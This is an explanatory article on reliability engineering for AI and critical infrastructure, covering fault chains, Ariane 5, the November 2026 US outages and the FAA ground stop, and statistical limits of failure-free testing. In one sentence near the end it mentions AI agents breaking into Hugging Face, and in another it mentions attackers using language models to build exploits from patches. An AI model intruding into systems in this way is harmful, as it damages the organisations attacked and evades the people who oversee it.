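# Reliability engineering for deployed AI systems, and the danger of unexplained failures in critical infrastructure

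## What reliability means for a system nobody fully understands

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail and how to make them fail less. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, telephone exchanges, power stations and other equipment whose designers could say what each part was for. Operators now apply the same methods to products that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Today AI mostly means machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers can measure what such software does but often cannot explain why it produced a particular output.

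When a system fails, its operator must decide whether to restart it, repair it or take it out of service, and that decision normally depends on the cause. An unexplained failure is one whose cause is still unknown when the operator has to decide. Working out what the operator loses in that case requires some terms, most of which predate AI.

### Reliability, accuracy, availability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. If T is the time of the first failure, the reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses almost the same definition in its AI risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), taken from an international standard, with "ability" in place of "probability". A reliability figure applies only to its stated period and conditions.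 A pumping station may have a reliability of 99% over a month and a much lower one over ten years, and neither figure applies during a flood unless the stated conditions include flooding. The operating envelope is the range of inputs, users and conditions that a reliability claim covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a specified envelope and documented evidence.

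Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, usually over a set of test cases. It doesn't measure how errors are distributed over time. Suppose a model chooses a pump speed once a minute and chooses correctly 99% of the time. It makes about 14 wrong choices in the 1,440 minutes of a day, and if the mistakes fall independently, the probability of a whole day without one is about one in two million. The average accuracy is the same whether those 14 mistakes are scattered through the day, when a full tank may absorb them, or come in a row on a freezing night, when they could do harm. Pan and colleagues therefore treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability, not reliability.

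Availability is the probability that a system is working at a given moment. Course notes on software engineering from Central Connecticut State University give the example of an availability of 0.999, meaning the system is up 99.9% of the time. A controller that drops out for one second every hour has a higher availability, over 99.97%, but is interrupted 24 times a day. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates and the mean time between failures to AI services, using status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Status data record outages well, but a service that stays up while giving wrong answers can still have a perfect record.

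*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A pumping station that shuts down at every doubtful sensor reading may be very safe but very unreliable. The paper also notes that availability and safety can conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other. Stopping a hospital ventilator or a city's water supply is itself dangerous, so an unreliable system in these settings is also unsafe.

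### From fault to error to failure

Avizienis and colleagues describe how things go wrong as a chain. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that users then see.

A hypothetical pump controller fills a water tank and switches the pump off when the tank is nearly full. Its fault is that the programmer stored the water level in tenths of a millimetre, in a variable whose largest possible value is 32,767, or about 3.28 metres. The utility's tanks are three metres high, so the fault stays dormant for years. Then the utility installs the controller on a five-metre tank. When the water passes 3.28 metres, the variable overflows and wraps round to a large negative number. The error is this stored level, which is far below empty. The pump therefore keeps running and the tank spills over, which is the failure.

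Many errors never cause a failure. A float switch near the rim, wired directly to the pump's power supply, would have shut off the pump before any water spilled, even with the wrong number in the controller. A failure can also start a second chain. If the spilled water reaches the electrical cabinet next door, the controller's failure is an external fault for the cabinet.

Engineers do not all use the three words in the same way. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026), a study of programs that run on a blockchain, uses the order above. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. Readers of incident reports need to check which convention the writer uses.

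A more substantive disagreement is over what a failure departs from. The CCSU notes define failure as a departure from the specification, the document that states what the system should do. Avizienis and colleagues define it as a departure from the function the system is there to serve. Suppose the pump controller's specification mentioned only tanks of up to three metres. The controller would then have complied with its specification even though the street got wet. Avizienis and colleagues count this as a failure and locate the fault in the specification. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences and may dispute whether it was one.

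### Random hardware failures and design faults

Pump motors fail at different times from heat, dirt and metal fatigue, but a large group of them fails at a steady rate that engineers can measure. If 1,000 motors have 50 breakdowns a year, the failure rate λ is 0.05 per motor per year. At that rate, the probability that a motor runs for t years without failing is R(t) = e^(−λt), or about 95% for one year. The utility can use the failure rate to plan its stock of spares without explaining any single breakdown.

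A design fault is a mistake in the design of a device or its software. It is present in every copy from the first day, does not come from wear, and causes a failure only when something triggers it. If the utility runs the pump controller at forty tall tanks, all forty controllers have the fault, and so does an identical backup at each tank. When one shared fault or condition makes several components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Avizienis and colleagues explain that identical backups protect against hardware that fails independently, but a design fault that the same trigger activates every time calls for a backup with a separate design.

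Failures from design faults may still look random because the conditions that trigger them occur irregularly. But the failure rate depends as much on how the component is used as on the component itself, so it changes when the use changes. For the same reason, according to the CCSU notes, removing a given percentage of a program's faults does not necessarily improve its reliability by that percentage, because the faults removed may be in code that users rarely run.

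The designers of the European rocket Ariane 5 prepared for one kind of failure, but its first flight, on 4 June 1996, failed from the other. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the accident. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, the units that measure its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a value related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in that software. According to extracts from the Board's report that Universität Bielefeld hosts, the standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The rocket veered off its path and broke up.

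The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody analysed or tested the units for that trajectory. The specification also required a unit to shut down its processor after any software exception. That rule makes sense for a random hardware failure, when a healthy spare can take over. But software, the Board remarked, "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system", and here the spare had the same fault.

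The Board also found the cause, and published its findings five weeks after starting work. Its members recovered both units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, read out their memory, checked the source code and reproduced the events in simulation. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) attributes the failure to specification and design errors in one piece of software.

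### What changes when the component learns from data

A learned component gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers choose a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program adjusts them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A large model has billions of weights. In the conventional pump controller, an engineer can point to the line that compares the water level with the limit, but a learned controller makes the same decision through a long series of multiplications. The engineer can print all of them, but none is wrong by itself.

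The chain from fault to failure still applies to learned components, but the fault is hard to identify. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires judgment. A bad output from a learned component may result from a gap in the training examples, wrong labels on some of them, a poorly chosen training target or use outside the operating envelope, and several of these explanations may fit the same incident. Faults in conventional software can also be hard to find. Avizienis and colleagues write that most faults left in large programs are "elusive", with triggers so intricate that engineers struggle to reproduce them. However, when engineers do find such a fault, they can edit the code responsible.

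The specification is incomplete as well, because teams use machine learning largely for tasks whose rules nobody could write down, such as recognising a leak from the sound of a pipe. They train the system on examples instead, and eventually a case comes up that the examples do not settle. Engineers then have to choose even what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it through invalid reasoning, and as a success any case where the system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the case to a person. Another engineer could reasonably decide both points the other way and would get a different reliability figure from the same records.

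Small changes in an AI system's input can alter its output. Pan and colleagues list this brittleness among the ways AI systems fail and give a reworded request as a typical trigger, but they do not measure how common such failures are. A conventional program's output can also change abruptly. The pump controller goes from correct to absurd within a tenth of a millimetre of water, but its programmer can find the jump by reading the code, while testers have to search for such jumps in a learned component. AI agents, which take a series of actions through software tools to complete a task, may also behave differently from one run to the next on the same task.

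Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it was trained or tested on. For example, a model that learned to schedule pumps from ten wet years may have to run during a drought and a ban on garden hoses, conditions that are new to it even though no part has worn out and no weight has changed. The utility could have written the critical limit of the conventional controller's envelope as a number, 3.28 metres, but at best it can define the model's envelope by describing a data set. It may therefore not notice when the model is operating outside that envelope.

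Retraining can adjust all of a model's weights together, so an update that improves pumping at night may also alter what happens at noon, and an engineer can't tell where to look by comparing the old and new weights. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its document collection or its tools change. A reliability case, the written argument behind a reliability claim, therefore has to state which changes require new tests. Every copy of a given version has the same weights, so a learned defect, like a design fault, is present in all of them. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes a second such agent a poor check on the first.

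### The parts that remain ordinary software

Much of an AI product is conventional software rather than a learned model. This software receives requests, checks passwords, reads databases, passes the model's output to other programs and raises alarms. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) divides an AI system into the model, the infrastructure that serves it, the application that calls it, monitoring, governance and daily operations, so that each failure goes to a team that can fix it. Engineers debug the software layers as they always have, by reproducing the failure, following the logs to a faulty line or setting, correcting it and rerunning the tests.

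Reliability work can be difficult even when the causes of failure are understandable. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures in the infrastructure behind language models, gives the example of a server that rejects calls with the standard code for too many requests. Clients may be resending failed requests all at once, in which case they need to spread out their attempts. Or the server may be failing to release slots it has finished using, in which case the server needs fixing. Both faults produce the same message, and neither involves the model.

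*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common such faults are. The researchers sampled 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into four groups, whose published counts add up to 370. The largest group, with 155 faults, covers infrastructure: incompatible software packages, wrong assumptions about the computer, faulty error handling, broken screens and misleading documentation. Another 86 fall under the agent's reasoning and control, but 48 of those concern the connection to the model's provider, such as a wrong model name or a miscount of the text sent.

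The sample favours faults that somebody understood, because Shah and colleagues drew it from closed issue reports and accepted code changes, and treated reports that nobody could reproduce as noise. It is good evidence that ordinary debugging can explain many failures of AI products, but it cannot show what share remains unexplained. In 47 of the faults, the problem lay in the error handling itself, where a program may suppress the message that would have identified the cause. Shah and colleagues argue that weak error handling and sparse logs make simple mistakes hard to diagnose. Some AI failures that seem inexplicable may therefore be ordinary software failures that were poorly recorded.

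### Three uses in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would quickly endanger lives, public order or the economy: electricity, water, transport, communications, hospitals and payments. AI is used in these systems in three ways, which differ in what can stop an error from causing a failure.

The first is advice, where a model forecasts demand and proposes a pumping schedule, and a person accepts or rejects it. A bad proposal remains an error inside the larger system until somebody acts on it, so the person is a safeguard if they have the time and knowledge to notice the error. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, even though no component appears to have failed on its own.

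When AI controls equipment, its output goes to the pump, valve or switch without a person in between. Only other devices, such as a float switch, can then stop an error from becoming a failure, and they have to act as fast as the machinery.

AI may also write or change the software that runs the equipment. This produces conventional code, which engineers can read, test and debug, and which can run without the AI. Faults in that code are design faults, which reach every station that installs it and may lie dormant for months. An agent with permission to change a live system's settings comes close to controlling it directly, regardless of its assigned role.

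In this third use, "cause" can mean either the fault in the program or the reason the AI system introduced it. A root cause is the fault, or combination of faults, whose removal would prevent a failure from recurring. If an AI system had written the pump controller, an engineer could find the undersized variable, replace it and be confident that this program would not overflow another tank. But the engineer might still not know why the system chose that variable, and the repair would give no assurance about the next program it writes.

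## Why an unexplained failure is more dangerous: the argument and the outages of November 2026

A utility can often get a failed pump controller working again by restarting it, without knowing why it failed. The restart clears the error (the wrong value in memory) but doesn't remove the fault that caused it. Several of the operator's later decisions depend on the cause, which a successful restart doesn't reveal. This is the argument for treating an unexplained failure as more dangerous than an explained one.

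### Decisions that depend on the cause

One decision that depends on the cause is how to prevent a recurrence. An engineer who knows that the water level overflowed a variable in the controller's program can enlarge the variable. Without that explanation, the engineer may replace the pump, the level sensor or the whole controller, and the street will flood again if the new controller runs the same program.

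The cause also determines which other stations are in danger. A corroded relay affects one station, while the undersized variable affects every station with a tall tank and no others. If the utility doesn't know the cause, it has to inspect all its stations or risk another failure.

Restarting can do harm. If water in the electrical cabinet stopped the controller, restoring the power could start a fire. Restarting a learned component reloads the same weights, so anything it learned wrongly is still there.

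The operator also needs to know whether the failure was an accident or an attack. Engineers want to restore service quickly after an accident, but after an attack they may need to keep machines disconnected, preserve evidence and change passwords, because an intruder who still has access can undo the repair or disable the backup.

Finally, the cause affects the estimated failure rate. If one of 100 controllers fails in a year, the simplest estimate is 0.01 failures per controller per year, or about one more failure next year. That estimate is reasonable if a part wore out. If the cause was a design fault that tall tanks trigger, next year's number depends on how many tall tanks the utility builds. If it was sabotage, last year's count is almost useless for predicting next year's.

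### One failure among 100 identical controllers

Suppose a utility runs 100 identical controllers and one fails. Its engineers think there is a 90% chance of a local fault, such as a bad relay, and a 10% chance of a shared fault that will soon stop the other 99. If the utility restarts the failed unit and carries on, the expected number of further failures is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 99 = 9.9.

All 9.9 expected failures come from the less likely cause, a shared fault. Nine times out of ten, the utility will see no failures and conclude that restarting was sensible, but one time in ten it will lose every station. Engineers who settle for the most probable explanation will therefore usually be right about the cause, but restarting may still be the wrong decision. Even if the chance of a shared fault were only 1%, the expected number of failures would be about one.

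The result depends on two assumptions: the 10% probability, and that a shared fault stops every station. If only tall tanks trigger the fault, it might stop 20 stations, and the expected number stopped would be two. The 10% is a judgment, and an operator who has never seen this kind of failure has little to base it on.

The utility could wait for more evidence, but by the time a second failure provided it, the utility would have lost another station, and perhaps many more. Suppose local faults occur at 0.01 per controller per year. The chance that a local fault stops any of the other 99 controllers within a day is then about 0.27%. If a shared fault would certainly stop another controller within that day, a second failure raises the probability of a shared fault from 10% to about 98%. A day without a second failure is weaker evidence against a shared fault than it seems, because the fault's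 trigger may not have occurred yet.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large computer systems in the United States failed within days of one another. *‘It’s not fine’*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the causes that most of the operators gave. *Questions about FAA funding roil Capitol Hill after nationwide ground stop* (Gringlas and Rose, 2026) also reported a fault at United Airlines.

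| System | Date | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Shortly before the ground stop | Email stopped working | A latent defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| Air traffic control | Friday 13 November | No departures nationwide for more than four hours | Several early explanations, then a bad router installation on a faulty fibre line |
| JPMorgan Chase | Monday 16 November | Banking services went down nationwide | An internal software bug |
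| United Airlines | Monday 16 November | Flight delays for about an hour | A technology problem unrelated to the ground stop |
| Apple | Tuesday 17 November | A major outage | An unspecified internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Tuesday 17 November | Disruption of its classified internal network | Temporary degradation during scheduled maintenance |

Most of these explanations are too brief to help anyone else. Microsoft's describes a dormant fault and its trigger, so another company with similar servers would at least know to test them under heavy load. Another bank can't tell from "an internal software bug" whether it has the same one.

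The ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off, left a much fuller public record. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control and pays a contractor, L3Harris, to operate the network that carries its radio and radar data. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Radio and radar signals became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and departures did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The FAA gave up availability to protect safety, and aircraft already in the air landed safely.

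Published cancellation counts differ, partly because they cover different periods. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the FAA's count of about 12,462 cancellations for 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines, and adds that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports nearly 10,000. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports more than 18,000 flights delayed or cancelled over three days, with an estimated 1.5 million passengers affected.

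### How the explanation of the ground stop changed

On the day of the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described a communication issue at all the centres (Afar, *FAA Issues Rare Nationwide Ground Stop*). Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The next day Duffy blamed either contractor error or faulty equipment (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026).

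By 15 November the FAA had located the trouble at two sites. L3Harris had been replacing a copper line with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and had replaced equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks before. Routers, the devices that direct traffic between parts of the network, had flooded it with data, making 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which the older equipment could not handle. MeriTalk quotes Duffy as saying that L3Harris had done the same work thousands of times without such trouble.

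T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, complained to the Los Angeles Times that officials had blamed a copper wire, then a vendor, then an overloaded network, then a router. Most of those statements describe parts of one chain of events. The routers sent the flood when the copper line was replaced, and the failure that controllers saw was unstable radio and radar signals. Officials still had not identified the underlying fault. Democratic senators made the same point in a letter of 17 November, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026): "Identifying the device that failed does not establish why it failed." That day Duffy told reporters that he had no clarity yet on the root cause.

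In an explanation published on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) said that two types of router were incompatible and that recently switching a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The company asked a router manufacturer for a software change as a lasting fix.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee the findings of a preliminary root cause analysis the next day. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his account. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. He came back on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. The forced installation set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and the resulting messages flooded the network.

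On 2 December Duffy gave senators a slightly different version. According to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, he said that L3Harris had created a loop of data by misconfiguring the router. The newest account comes from Cisco Systems, which made the older routers that the flood overwhelmed. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from early December, Cisco's own review concluded that L3Harris had placed routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, although such routers are better suited to its centre. Duffy and Cisco both maintain that the two types of router can work together if properly integrated. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says that the newly installed device, made by its subsidiary Juniper, performed exactly as L3Harris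 had configured it.

The accounts largely agree on what happened but not on what has to change. If the cause was a forced installation on a bad line, L3Harris needs to supervise its technicians better. If it was an incompatibility, new software is needed, and if the router was in the wrong place, it has to be moved. Bedford also acknowledged a design flaw in the network that allowed work at one remote site to disturb most of the country. Several of these explanations may be correct at once, since removing any one of the faults might have prevented the ground stop. Removing only one would leave the others in place. Duffy's assurance that "this particular incident will not happen again" is believable, but it covers only a repeat of the same sequence of events.

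WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that 68 devices of the same model were already running when this one caused so much trouble. L3Harris has not said why, and no published account explains it. The FAA therefore faced a real version of the controller problem, with one failed unit and dozens like it in service. The fibre fault at El Dorado suggests a local cause, but does not explain why equipment at Amarillo also malfunctioned.

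Everyone who has explained the ground stop so far has a stake in the explanation. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million for the 2026 fiscal year, Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sell the equipment, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. On 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy says L3Harris has withheld its network logs, but L3Harris says FAA officials began reading them at its headquarters on 14 November. Bedford told reporters that the FAA had not been able to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

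Knowing the cause of a failure makes prevention possible, but an earlier outage suggests that somebody still has to look for the same weakness in the next installation. In November 2009, a router upgrade by a predecessor of L3Harris delayed hundreds of flights in the US. Hanson writes that the inspector general traced the outage to a technician who had misconfigured a router. An FAA report also found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed, much as failed alarms left operators unaware of trouble before the North American blackout of 2003. So the FAA and its contractor had known for years that one badly configured router could disrupt air traffic and that poor monitoring could prolong the disruption. According to Cisco's review, slow detection again prolonged the failure in 2026.

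### Ruling out an attack before knowing the cause

Within hours, officials began to play down the possibility of an attack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the day of the ground stop that there was no indication "as of yet" of an attack. He also said that officials could not rule anything out, as Campbell notes in *FAA issues rare full ground stop, airplanes stuck on tarmacs nationwide*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said of the outages in the following days, "This is not a cyberattack," and attributed them to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected to the companies' similar assurances: "if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?"

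Investigators can rule out an attack without finding the root cause, but only with particular kinds of evidence. At El Dorado, they could show that the flood began when a known technician connected a known device. They could also compare the device's software with the manufacturer's original, review a complete record of logins and changed settings, and reproduce the flood in a laboratory with the same configuration. If they found no sign of tampering in any of this, they could reasonably dismiss an attack while still arguing over whether the equipment or the installation was at fault. Intelligence agencies may also have information about foreign governments that they cannot publish, which outsiders therefore cannot judge.

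Finding no evidence of an attack is informative only if someone has searched and the search would probably have found an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack is 5% before anyone looks, and a search would detect four attacks in five. Finding nothing then lowers the chance to about 1%. If the search would detect only one attack in five, the chance falls only to about 4%. Duffy later told senators that L3Harris had monitored its network inadequately. If he is right, the FAA's statement of 15 November that it had no indication of a cyberattack was weaker evidence than it sounded. By L3Harris's account, FAA officials had been reading the logs for a day when the agency made that statement.

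The later accounts all describe an accident, so Clayton was probably right about the ground stop. But his public explanation gave a plausible alternative to an attack without describing any search for intruders. It also covered separate organisations, and evidence from a router in Arkansas cannot rule out an attack on a bank or the NSA.

History gives some support to a presumption of accident. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a nationwide ground stop in 2023 also raised fears of a cyberattack, until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files. Presuming an accident helps an operator decide where to look first, but it doesn't justify reconnecting machines that an intruder may still control.

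### AI, rushed patches and chance

Public discussion of the outages mixed three claims: that AI caused them, that AI had found so many flaws that companies were patching their systems too fast, and that the timing was a coincidence.

Nobody has shown that an AI system caused the ground stop. People suspected one mostly because of the timing. Days earlier, the FAA had announced that SMART, an AI tool that suggests routes and schedules to controllers, was active in the airspace of all 22 centres. Duffy at first said that the ground stop affected all the centres too. When a reporter asked Mullin about a connection, he replied that officials were looking at it. The FAA then put the number of affected centres at 17, which no longer matched SMART's coverage, and every later account traces the flood to routers. Duffy has said that SMART played no role.

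There is even less evidence about the other outages. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. Marlin suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency and gave AI as an example. Neither offered evidence that connected an AI system to a particular outage. AI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July, but that shows only that an AI cause was possible.

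If patching caused the outages, AI's role was indirect. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI now finds vulnerabilities in huge numbers of systems very quickly, which puts companies and agencies under pressure to patch them all at once. Google's threat researchers gave some support for this urgency, reporting that attackers were using language models to study software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack on it. Companies therefore have less time to patch than they used to. Clayton also blamed patching and upgrades.

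Some of the stated causes fit this explanation better than others. Apple's internal update could have been a security patch, though Apple did not say so. JPMorgan Chase's bug and Microsoft's latent defect could have arrived with a recent patch or been there for years. The NSA described its maintenance as scheduled and routine, which does not suggest a rush. The ground stop fits worst, because L3Harris was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued and had first tried to replace it in October. But the modernisation of air traffic systems was itself being sped up, and a September report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned that this raised the risk of outages, according to Gringlas and Rose. Records of what each organisation changed, why, and who or what had found the flaw would settle the patching question, but the operators'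 public explanations do not include that detail.

Those who attribute the outages to chance point to the different causes the operators gave. The Wall Street Journal called the outages unrelated. Marlin disagreed, saying that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable".

### How unlikely are six outages in a week?

A Poisson calculation can test Marlin's claim. It applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number of major outages per week, the probability of six or more in a given week is

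P(N ≥ 6) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120).

There is no agreed count of major outages, so λ has to be an assumption. At an average of one a week, the probability is 0.0006, or about one week in 1,700. That seems to support Marlin. But nobody chose this particular week in advance. People noticed it because it was unusual, and they would have noticed any other week like it. Over 13 years, or 676 weeks, the probability of at least one such week is

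1 − (1 − 0.0006)^676 ≈ 33%.

If there is one major outage every two weeks, the same calculation gives about 1%. Halving the assumed rate, which nobody has measured, therefore makes the coincidence very surprising rather than unremarkable.

The count of six is equally uncertain. The Los Angeles Times lists a failure at the hotel company Marriott and leaves out United, so a combined list has seven outages. Six may also be too high, because a one-hour delay at a single airline might not count as major in an ordinary week, and reporters were paying unusual attention after the ground stop. If outages average one a week, the chance that at least one week in 13 years has five or more is about 92%, and the chance that at least one has seven or more is about 5%.

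A steady rate is also an assumption. If hurried patching, or anything else, had temporarily raised the average to three a week, the probability of six or more in a week would be about 8%, roughly 140 times the probability at one a week. The cluster is therefore some evidence of a busier period, although choosing a rate after seeing the result can make a theory look good. It does not show why the rate might have risen, because many companies changing their systems at once would produce the same cluster whether AI or people had found the flaws.

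### Restoring service without a diagnosis

The ground stop is also the best argument against insisting on a diagnosis. L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, the network stabilised, and departures resumed the same evening, more than two weeks before Bedford presented even a preliminary cause. The FAA disabled the broadcasting function on the routers that had started the flood and on about 60 similar ones as a precaution. This treated the fault as shared, so the FAA did not need to know whether it was.

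The controller example shows when this is a good policy. Suppose the utility can reliably prevent the failure by switching off a suspect function in each of the other 99 controllers, at 5% of the cost of a failure per controller. Switching it off everywhere costs as much as 4.95 failures, about half of the 9.9 expected if the utility does nothing. A free and perfect diagnosis would be better still, because the utility would take the precaution only if the fault was shared, at an average cost of about half a failure. But if the precaution costs only 0.1% as much as a failure, taking it everywhere costs about a tenth of one failure. A diagnosis can then save hardly anything, so there is little reason to leave customers without water while engineers look for the cause.

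An operator can isolate a fault without knowing its cause, but still has to know where it is. At the FAA, locating it took hours, and an agency employee helped find the apparent source at El Dorado. Isolation also works only if the rest of the system can run without the isolated part and the same fault isn't about to appear elsewhere. An attacker can defeat isolation by moving to another machine.

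An operator can isolate an AI component in the same way if a simpler program or a person can take over its work. Disconnecting one copy of a model is not enough when the others have the same weights and receive similar inputs. Returning to an earlier version, or giving a new version to a few users first, makes isolation easier because the operator already knows what to remove.

Isolation is also a temporary measure, and its drawbacks grow with time. The FAA stopped installing the new routers after the ground stop. L3Harris plans to convert more than 3,600 of them, and at the time of the senators' letter it had installed 400, of which 69 were operational. The senators wanted independent validation and tested rollback procedures before the work resumed. The FAA could reopen the airspace on 13 November by cutting off two sites, but it can't replace its copper lines by isolating sites. It needs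 to know what went wrong with the router at El Dorado before it can install the rest.

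## How much reliability testing and redundancy can establish

When the router at El Dorado flooded the air traffic network, 68 devices of the same model were already in service. An operator might reasonably have expected the next installation to go well. Engineers can calculate how strongly a record without failures supports that expectation, and it is usually less than it seems. When the record is too short to support their claim, they often add a second system as a backup, which helps only if the two seldom fail together.

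### The bound for failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and its operator wants to claim that λ is no higher than some limit r. As with the pump motors, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). A system whose true rate was exactly r would get through the test with probability e^(−rt), and a worse system would get through less often. The operator makes the test long enough for this probability to fall to 5%:

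e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

A run of 3/r hours without a failure therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the run must last 4.6/r hours, because ln(100) is about 4.6. A test that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7/r hours for 95% confidence. The same formulas apply to a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shut-off, with demands in place of hours.

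| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives one failure in a billion hours as a typical requirement for aircraft flight control.

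A 95% confidence level means the test is demanding enough that a system with a failure rate above r would have failed it at least 95% of the time. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same bounds for safety software, but describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target, which is a different claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a probability for the failure rate itself also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

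Frequent updates make a low failure rate much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system and replaces them all with a new version every week. Each version gets 1,000 × 168 = 168,000 hours of use. If no copy fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/168,000, or about 1.8 failures per 100,000 hours. At that rate the 1,000 copies would have three failures in an average week, so a week without failures is weak evidence that the version is reliable enough for a hospital or a power station. After a year without failures the company would have 8.7 million hours, enough for a bound 52 times lower, but only if it could show that all 52 versions were equally reliable. To demonstrate a rate below one failure in a billion hours within a single week, it would need about 18 million copies running without failure.

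### Looking for a shorter test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined several ways around this problem. Their target was a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a failure would be over a million years with one test machine and 114 years with 10,000.

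One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from debugging. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, then use a "reliability growth model" to project the improvement forward. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the wait for the 23rd fault to appear would be about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

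Testing can be much quicker for a system that makes few decisions. If the system receives one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 16 days. At one input a day, as for a program that sets a daily pumping schedule, it takes 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so they can't be tested this quickly. Butler and Finelli also warn that testers have to check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it. If a language model writes the pumping schedule, an engineer may have to do the checking.

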